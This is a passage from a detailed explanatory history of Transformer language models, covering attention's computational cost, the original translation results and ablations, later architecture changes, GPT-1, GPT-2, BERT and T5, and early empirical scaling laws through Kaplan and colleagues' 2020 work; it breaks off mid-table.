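It is still unclear how much of the quadratic cost is unavoidable. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2023) proved that even approximate self-attention must take quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is false. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture. The refutation removed the argument against a faster method but did not supply such a method.

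*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gave a faster algorithm for very short vectors. Its running time is nearly proportional to n when queries and keys have two or three entries, and grows as n^1.6 when they have eight. For the 64 entries of a 2017 head, the paper's formula gives n^1.94, which would reduce the running time at a million tokens by a factor of about 2.3, before counting the algorithm's overheads. The paper also derived a quadratic lower bound for vectors whose length grows with the text. That bound depends on a different conjecture, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which the October result did not refute. Practical programs such as FlashAttention compute exact attention with less memory, but they still make all the comparisons.

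### Translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100 graphics processors. The base model took 12 hours to train. The big model, which was twice as wide and had 213 million parameters, took three and a half days. The English-German data had 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English-French data 36 million. The table gives BLEU scores on the standard 2014 news tests and estimated training compute. GNMT is Google's 2016 LSTM translator, shown in the table after additional training to optimize BLEU. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

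| Model | English-German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English-French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
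| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The most striking result was on English-German, where the base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with no more than about a third of the compute of any single-model rival. The big model scored another BLEU point higher but used as much compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. On English-French, the base model did worse than all the others, while the big model scored highest with about a fifth of the compute of its single-model rivals.

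Published versions of these scores differ. The paper's text gives the English-French score as 41.0 in one place, but its abstract and results table give 41.8. An earlier abstract by Vaswani and colleagues, still in the conference's records, gives 27.5 for English-German and 41.1 for English-French. All of these scores for the big model are higher than those of earlier single models.

Vaswani and colleagues made rough estimates of compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's speed. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives only about 10^19 for the big model, less than half the listed figure, probably because the chips often ran below the estimated speed. The estimates still help separate the gains from hardware and design. Google's recurrent model for English-French took six days on 96 processors, or 576 processor-days, about 20 times the big Transformer's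 28. The Transformer's processors were about 3.4 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about six for its design and training method.

To test whether the design was useful beyond translation, the team also trained a four-layer Transformer to parse English, which means dividing a sentence into nested phrases. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100. Recurrent encoder-decoders had done poorly on this task when data were scarce. With about 17 million more sentences, most of which other programs had parsed, the Transformer scored 92.7. The best specialized parser scored 93.3.

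### Which parts mattered

The team changed one feature of the base model at a time and measured English-German BLEU on a different test set, where the base model scored 25.8.

| Change | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 1 head instead of 8 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | 5.01 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | 5.16 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 | 6.11 |
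| 8 layers | 25.5 | 4.88 |
| Feed-forward width of 4,096 | 26.2 | 4.75 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | 5.77 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | 4.67 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 | 4.92 |

Using several heads instead of one improved the score by less than a point, and removing dropout hurt more than using a single head. Size mattered more than most design details, as Vaswani and colleagues said they had expected. The paper has one score per variant and no estimate of how much scores vary between identical runs, so differences of two or three tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

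Label smoothing, a training method that rewards the model for leaving some probability on words other than the correct one, made perplexity worse but improved the translations.

None of the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" replaced attention with recurrence while keeping everything else the same. The Transformer beat models that differed from it in training methods as well as layers, so the translation results can't show how much of the gain came from attention. Kaplan and colleagues later compared Transformers with LSTMs on language modelling, which was a more direct test.

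### How the authors came to it

Uszkoreit had worked on the 2016 model that compared sentences using attention without a recurrent network, and he thought the approach could do much more. He has recalled that many colleagues were sceptical, as was his father, a well-known computational linguist. He persuaded Ashish Vaswani to try it, along with Illia Polosukhin, who needed a fast way to answer questions in Google Search. Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first versions. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones joined and tested many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez merged their own related project into the effort.

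By Uszkoreit's account, the early model was only about as good as an LSTM. Then Noam Shazeer overheard a conversation about it in a corridor, joined the team and wrote his own version of the code, which markedly improved the results. A note in the paper credits him with the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position signal. Removing parts also contributed a good deal to the final design. According to NVIDIA, which hosted a discussion of the work in 2024, Jones said the team began removing parts to see how much worse the model would get, "and to our surprise it started getting better."

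Gomez said at the same event that the team had wanted from the first day to build a model for every type of data, and that the general name "Transformer" reflected this. The documents from 2017 partly support him. The paper ends with plans to apply the design to images, audio and video, and Uszkoreit wrote in his post that such work had already begun. Neither contains a forecast that a larger Transformer trained on ordinary text would answer questions or write programs. Shazeer seems to have expected more than the paper stated. Kaiser remembers him suggesting to Google's executives, around the time of publication, that they replace the search index with one huge Transformer, an idea that even Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

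In 2024 Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines and the Transformer to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have happened on steam, but it would have been "a pain". On this view, recurrent networks could eventually have led to the same progress, but the Transformer made it easier.

### What current models have kept

Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, found models from 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019. Queries, keys and values, multiple heads, residual connections, and the alternation of attention with feed-forward layers all remain in wide use. Most of the individual parts have changed:

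| Part | 2017 | Common in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Position | sines and cosines added to the input | rotated queries and keys; no signal in some layers |
| Keys and values | separate for every head | shared between heads, or compressed |
| Feed-forward layer | one network | many networks, with a few active per token |
| Normalization | after each sub-layer | usually before it |
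| Reach of attention | the whole text in every layer | often a window or a selection of tokens |

RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. A query at position 7 rotates seven units and a key at position 5 rotates five, so their positions affect the dot product only through the difference of two. Sharing keys and values among query heads shrinks the KV cache. Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every head had its own.

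In mixture-of-experts models, a router chooses which of many feed-forward networks, called experts, process each token. This lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts and uses nine for each token, according to BestHub's *What Sets the Latest LLMs Apart*. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token.

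The largest changes are to attention itself, and aim to reduce computation that grows with the square of the text's length. In the Inkling model, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, 55 of the 66 layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and the other 11 attend to the whole text. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which several other developers have adopted, uses a lightweight indexer to score the earlier tokens and runs full attention only on the best matches, often 2,048 of them. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its own computation is quadratic. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) removed this quadratic step by arranging summaries of the keys in a tree, which each query searches from the top down. Existing models needed only about a billion tokens of further training to use it.

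Such methods have greatly reduced the computation needed to process long texts. In December 2026 the company Subquadratic released a sparse-attention model that accepts four million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a wait for the first word of an answer of 10.28 seconds for one million tokens and 45 seconds for four million. Four times the text took 4.4 times as long, whereas purely quadratic growth would have made the wait 16 times as long.

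Recurrence has also returned. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers update a fixed-size memory as they go through the text, and only 24 use attention over all earlier tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 recurrent layers of a type called Mamba-2 and 12 attention layers. Unlike LSTMs, these recurrent layers can process many tokens in parallel during training, so they avoid the problem that led Vaswani and colleagues to give up recurrence.

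Developers have not settled on a replacement for full attention. The Chinese company MiniMax tried a linear form that takes less compute, then returned to full attention for its M2 model, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). MiniMax's M3 model, released in June 2026, used sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, and its successor, released in October, used it in all 60. IBM's Granite 4.1, released in April 2026, still used full attention in every layer.

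## Larger models and the first measurements of scaling, 2017–2019

A translation program learns from a limited supply of sentences that people have already translated, but a language model can train on any text. So from 2018 several groups trained Transformers on large collections of books and web pages, a stage now called pretraining. Over the same years, other researchers, working largely separately, measured how fast error falls as data and models grow.

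### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes a model that used only the decoder half of the Transformer and had 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, making 100 passes through the collection. They then fine-tuned it for each task by adding a small output layer and training the network on labelled examples, usually for only three passes. To have the model judge whether one sentence followed from another, they joined the two with a separator.

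The fine-tuned model set records on 9 of 12 tasks, often beating systems designed for a single task. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it raised the record accuracy from 77.6 to 86.5 per cent. On one of the smaller datasets, with 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0 per cent, below the 61.7 per cent of an LSTM trained on several tasks together. OpenAI said in its announcement that learning without labels suited the growth in compute and raw text, but that its practical uses were often still limited.

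Four months later Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, which used the encoder half of the Transformer instead. They hid 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. The larger BERT also beat the smaller one on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples, and Devlin and colleagues thought this was the first convincing evidence that "extreme" model sizes help even with so little labelled data.

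BERT uses the text on both sides of a gap, which helps it classify text but makes it awkward for writing text, because the words to the right don't exist yet. At the start of 2019 it was not at all obvious that OpenAI had picked the better objective.

### GPT-2 and tasks without training

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) tested what GPT-2 could do without fine-tuning. The researchers reasoned that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a page may quote a remark in French and then give the English, and a model that predicts the English well has done some translating. They collected 8 million pages (40 GB of text) that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and trained models of four sizes to predict the next token.

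They then posed each task as text for the model to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get a translation, they wrote some English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

The table shows three of the tests. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of it. In the Children's Book Test, the model chooses a missing noun from ten options. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia articles.

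| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, nouns | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 8.6 | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |
| Previous best | 99.8 | 59.2% | 85.7% | 18.3 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. On the eighth, which consists of individual sentences in shuffled order, GPT-2's perplexity was nearly twice the record.

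Its results on other tasks were much weaker in absolute terms, and these were the ones that changed minds:

- **Questions about a passage:** 55 out of 100, as good as or better than three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 labelled questions. People score about 89.
- **French to English:** 11.5 BLEU, although the filtering had left only about 10 MB of French in the training text. The best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5.
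- **Factual questions:** 4.1 per cent correct, about five times as many as the smallest model. Systems that looked up documents got 30 to 50 per cent.
- **Summaries:** barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

Radford and colleagues called this performance "far from use-able" in practice. People were impressed that one model, trained only to predict text, could do all of these things a little, and that the larger versions usually did them better. All four models were still improving on unseen text when training stopped.

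The LAMBADA result also shows how much a score can depend on the way the test is run. GPT-2's raw accuracy was only 52.7 per cent because it often chose a word that continued the sentence, when the task was to predict the last word. A filter that ruled out common function words added 10.6 points, while doubling the model's size from 762 million parameters added 3.

OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and expected scores to rise further with more compute and data. It named writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents among the likely uses, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam.

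That October, Google introduced a still larger model, T5, developed by Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and colleagues. Its largest version had 11 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as BERT, and was trained on about 750 GB of cleaned web text. T5 was a full encoder-decoder, whose decoder learned to generate short runs of tokens that had been removed from the input. Every task, even classification, was framed as generating text from text, but the model was still fine-tuned on labelled examples. T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, just below the human score of 89.8. Raffel and colleagues also tested how best to use four times as much compute. Longer training helped, and a larger model generally helped somewhat more.

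### Learning curves

None of these papers gives a formula that a developer could use to calculate the next model's loss before training it. Researchers had studied that question earlier. In 1993, to avoid wasting computer time on poor classifiers, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs trained each candidate on small subsets of the data, fitted a power law plus a constant to its test error, and extrapolated to decide which one to train in full. Michele Banko and Eric Brill (2001) used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", and found that accuracy kept rising as the data grew.

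*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, reports that Banko and Brill's errors appear to follow a power law, and applies their approach to modern neural networks in four fields. The team split each dataset into nested subsets, starting at a tenth of a per cent or less of the data and roughly doubling each time. At each size they searched for the model that did best on a fixed validation set, so the resulting curve shows how much more data helps when the model is also adjusted. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

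In every field, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Error cut from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
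| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain these smaller ones. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data. For word prediction with a two-layer LSTM, it grew as the 0.69th power of the data, so ten times the text required about five times the parameters. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a company could estimate in advance how much data and compute it would need for a target accuracy, and that chip designers could estimate the benefit of faster hardware.

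Of the domains in this table, language showed the slowest fall in error as data grew, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Someone using these results to decide where to invest in 2017 would have chosen speech or images. But the exponents measure only how fast error falls, and GPT-2 suggested that even slow improvement in language might bring a wide range of abilities.

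They also found that a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. In word-level language modeling, LSTMs and a quite different recurrent network had nearly the same exponent. If that held generally, researchers could save compute by comparing designs on small datasets. But the team tested no Transformers, and on the largest datasets their models had higher error than predicted. They took this as a sign of poor tuning, and better batch sizes and learning rates did close much of the gap. Their explanation is reasonable, but a law becomes hard to refute if every departure from it counts as a tuning error.

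### A formula for model size and data together

The Baidu curves had one input, the amount of data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted the error for any combination of model and dataset. They trained grids of 42 to 49 combinations on each of six image datasets and three text datasets, shrinking some models to 1/4,096 of their full parameter count. A small model stopped benefiting from more data at some point, and a small dataset stopped rewarding a larger model. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

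error ≈ a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c

D is the amount of data, N the number of parameters and c a floor that neither can lower. If the model is tiny, the second term dominates and extra data barely matters. (The full version has a further adjustment for models so small that they do little better than guessing.)

To test the formula, they fitted it to small runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they fitted it to runs with at most 1/16 of the parameters and 1/8 of the data. The predictions for larger combinations of model and data were off by 4.5 per cent on average. In a similar test with a Transformer on WikiText-103, the average error was 0.5 per cent.

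They also worked out how to reach a given error with the least compute. Compute is proportional to N × D, and minimizing that product while holding the error fixed gives

α × a × D^(−α) = β × b × N^(−β)

At this point, one per cent more data would reduce the error as much as one per cent more parameters. If the left side is larger, the developer should shift compute from parameters to data. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 gave very different answers to the question of how to divide compute between the two for large language models. In 2019 the question took up a short passage in the discussion, as an example of a possible use of the formula.

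The same formula worked well for models some 16 times larger than those used to fit it, but the minimum loss it implied was not a limit on language models in general. The published values for WikiText-103 imply a minimum of about 3.2 nats per word, or a perplexity of 24, yet the record was already 18.3 and GPT-2 had reached 17.5. Rosenfeld and colleagues had enlarged only one part of a single design and left all training settings unchanged, a restriction they acknowledged.

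### How fast training runs were growing

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured the growth of the largest training runs. They estimated the number of operations used to train well-known systems, either by counting them from the network's design or by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed, assuming that chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

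Language models were far below the top of this range. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10^23. GPT-1 was trained on roughly a billion words, repeated 100 times, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 7 × 10^19. A laboratory willing to spend as much on text as DeepMind had on Go could have used about 2,000 times the compute of GPT-1 without waiting for better chips.

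OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the pace "astoundingly fast". It could not last. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. If compute grew tenfold a year at constant prices, the hardware for a run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years, and $1 trillion was OpenAI's figure for the world's entire annual hardware budget.

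AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original version of OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. In its first revisions, OpenAI made small corrections to both figures and added results back to 1959, which showed training compute doubling about every two years until 2012.

*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), using a larger collection of models, estimated that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. OpenAI's trend line was steeper because its series ended with two unusually large game-playing systems. Growth has still continued for much longer than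 a sceptic in 2018 might have guessed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though total spending is not the same as the size of one training run.

### The Bitter Lesson, and who bet on scale

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps for a while, but computation soon gets much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries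 rather than build in their own discoveries.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. He argued that human ingenuity was as necessary as before, but now went into designing networks and datasets. He added that children learn from far fewer examples than networks do, that Moore's law was slowing, and that the energy use of large networks was already a concern.

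The Baidu measurements partly support both positions. Switching to a better training algorithm, Adam, lowered the error of character models by about 5 per cent. By the exponent Baidu measured, training on 1.7 times as much data would give the same reduction. Ingenuity therefore helps, but a company can match a gain of that size by collecting more text, and can then do so again. Sutton's essay generalizes from a few famous successes rather than from measurements like these, and it gives no way to calculate how much more computation a given improvement will take.

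Some people were already acting on the idea. Amodei joined Baidu in 2014 to work on speech recognition. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled trying the simplest changes he could think of, such as more layers, more data and longer training, and seeing the results improve each time. He credited this partly to beginner's luck, and said GPT-1 convinced him that language was the area in which to try the same approach on a larger scale. He was speaking ten years later, after the approach had succeeded, but a paper from the time, Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which he co-wrote, supports part of his account. As Hestness and colleagues noted, the error of a 68-million-parameter model in that paper fell as a power law with more data.

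By 2019 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the GPT-2 paper with Ilya Sutskever and others. Sutskever had argued for large networks since 2014. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars, much of it on computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Amodei and two of GPT-2's main authors, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, then joined Kaplan and colleagues in measuring how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and compute.

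## The 2020 scaling laws and proposed explanations

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Earlier teams had compared several tasks or designs, but Kaplan's team concentrated on predicting the next token with a decoder-only Transformer, which they trained at a much wider range of sizes.

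### The experiments

The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from WebText2, an expanded version of GPT-2's training set with 20.3 million web pages. The team held back 660 million tokens for measuring loss. A standard run took 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the whole collection.

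Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary and position vectors out of N. In a Transformer of the usual proportions, the remaining parameters number about

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

By this formula, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters, but its vocabulary vectors contain another 6.4 million. Models with different numbers of layers appeared to follow different trends when the team included the vocabulary parameters, but all except the shallowest and most oddly proportioned models fell on a single line when it left them out. Researchers later found that leaving them out had affected the advice on how large to make a model.

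With N held fixed, changing the network's shape (its number of layers, width or number of attention heads) changed the loss by only a few per cent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 numbers per vector had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 layers and width of 1,600. By the team's law for model size, removing about a third of the parameters would raise the loss by the same 3 per cent. Shape therefore has some effect, but a small one compared with making a model a hundred times larger.

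As the models grew, they also improved on kinds of text they had not trained on, such as books and Wikipedia articles. Their loss on this text was somewhat higher than on WebText2, but the two losses fell in parallel.

### Three power laws

The team measured the effect of each quantity when the others were not holding the model back:

- parameters: L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- training tokens: L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
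- compute: L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ample data, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and brings it to 2.19.

| Quantity | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
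|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | 1,500 times |
| Compute | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase in it must be split between a larger model and more training. Ten times the compute allows a model only about five times as large.

The compute law also assumes that developers waste no compute. A larger batch of text gives a better estimate of the gradient, but beyond the critical batch size the improvement hardly justifies the extra text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss a model had reached, not directly on the model's size, and that it doubled for every 13 per cent fall in loss. Their runs mostly used a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, so they calculated how much compute each run would have needed with efficient small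 batches and fitted the law to the adjusted figures.

### Model size and data together

A large model trained on little text starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text stops falling. To describe this overfitting, the team combined the laws for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, slightly different from those in the separate laws. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and the formula reduces to the law for parameters; with unlimited model size, it reduces to the law for data. Unlike the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier, it has no term for irreducible loss.

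With these values, the formula gives the following losses:

| Parameters | 2.29 billion tokens | 22.9 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.80 | 2.69 | 2.68 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.59 | 2.31 | 2.25 |

Training on ten times as much text lowers the smaller model's loss by 0.11 nats and the larger model's by 0.28. Text beyond that would barely improve the smaller model. To keep overfitting negligible, the amount of text had to grow in proportion to N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large needed about five times as much text.

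The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps. Its form is partly a guess. Kaplan and colleagues chose it so that overfitting would shrink in proportion to 1/D when data are plentiful, based on a simple argument about random noise. They said they would not have been very confident in that argument without the good fit.

### Why the advice was to build larger models

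Developers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that this wasted compute, because larger models learn more from each token. A very large model needed almost 100 times less text than the smallest one to reach the same loss. Training a larger model and stopping early could therefore take less compute.

They worked out how much larger from a formula for the loss after S training steps, adjusted for batch size:

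L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, and the second is the reduction still available from further training. With a fixed amount of compute, enlarging the model lowers the first term but leaves enough for fewer training steps, which raises the second. The loss is lowest when the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10 per cent, of the first, so developers should stop training while the loss is still about 10 per cent above its eventual level.

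Because this percentage is the same at every scale, each term has to fall in proportion to the total loss L. That determines how fast the model, the batch B and the number of steps must grow:

- N ∝ L^(−1/0.077) = L^(−13.0)
- B ∝ L^(−1/0.21) = L^(−4.8)
- S ∝ L^(−1/0.76) = L^(−1.3)

Compute is proportional to N × B × S, so it grows as L^(−19.1). Model size accounts for 13.0 of the 19.1, so N grows as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues calculated this exponent as 0.71 and measured it directly as 0.73 from their best runs. With the measured exponent, the number of tokens grows as C^0.27.

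| Increase in compute | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| 1 million times | 24,000 times | 42 times |

Most of the extra tokens would go into larger batches, which many processors can share, so training would take hardly any more steps. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2 per cent of its eventual loss, the recommended method used a model 2.7 times as large and 65 per cent less compute to reach the same loss. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hestness and colleagues had found instead that LSTMs needed data to grow faster than model size.

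A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size for a given compute budget needed at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. But when models near the best size perform almost as well, it is hard to measure how the best size grows with compute, and a small error in the exponent produces a large error in predicted size over several orders of magnitude. In 2022 other researchers put the exponent close to 0.5 instead of 0.73. Over a millionfold increase in compute, those two exponents imply model sizes that differ by a factor of 24.

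### What Kaplan and colleagues were unsure of

Kaplan and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their own work. They had no solid theory for any of the laws, so it was hard to know when to trust them. They had not adjusted their methods for limiting overfitting to suit each dataset, and they might have missed other settings that affect scaling. They also had not tried higher learning rates, which set the size of each parameter adjustment, for runs that stopped early, although their advice relied on such runs. They warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what models can do, just as one can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies produce it.

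The laws also contradict each other if extended far enough. Under the recommended allocation, tokens grow only as C^0.27, so by the data law the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). By the compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.05), which eventually takes it below the minimum the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and said the estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way.

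They concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. More speculatively, they suggested that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, so that 1.7 nats would be roughly the irreducible loss of language. But the contradiction, and therefore the predicted limit, depends largely on their estimate of how slowly data should grow with compute, which later needed correction. If tokens grew as the square root of compute, the data law would allow the loss to fall as C^(−0.048), and the two predictions would hardly diverge.

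### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 a larger OpenAI team tested whether the laws were peculiar to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, as well as compressed video and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case a power law plus a constant fitted the loss:

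L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

| Data | α for compute | L∞ (nats per token) | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | none fitted | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | C^0.65 |
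| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.14 | C^0.69 |

For 8 × 8 images, a model with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated minimum loss of about 600 nats, and the power law held nearly to that minimum. On larger images, models were still far from the minimum for those images.

Henighan and colleagues had not expected the best model size to grow at nearly the same rate for such different data. The agreement seemed to confirm the advice to spend most new compute on larger models. But the same group had estimated all these exponents in similar ways, so any bias in the method could have affected all of them. Henighan and colleagues found the contradiction between the compute and data laws in images too, and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

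The experiments also suggested that progress can continue after a loss curve flattens. The team took models trained to generate 32 × 32 images and fine-tuned them to classify photographs. Classification error kept falling with model size, following a power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost levelled off. A very small reduction in loss can therefore reflect information that matters for a task.

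A fitted constant can be higher than the true minimum loss, however. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero. On a test harder than the training problems, the fitted constant was still 0.14 nats when the team varied compute and 0.28 nats when they varied model size.

### The missing constant

The language laws had no constant, because the loss on text showed no sign of levelling off. Leaving it out affects both the exponents and the forecasts. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted published results for six models from the Pythia family with and without a constant. Including it nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They expected the same of the OpenAI results. The exponent for text in the table above is therefore not directly comparable with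 the others.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Take Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameters between a million and a billion, and compare it with a curve that has an irreducible loss of 1 nat (an invented value) and matches the law at both ends of that range:

| Parameters | Pure power law | Power law plus 1 nat |
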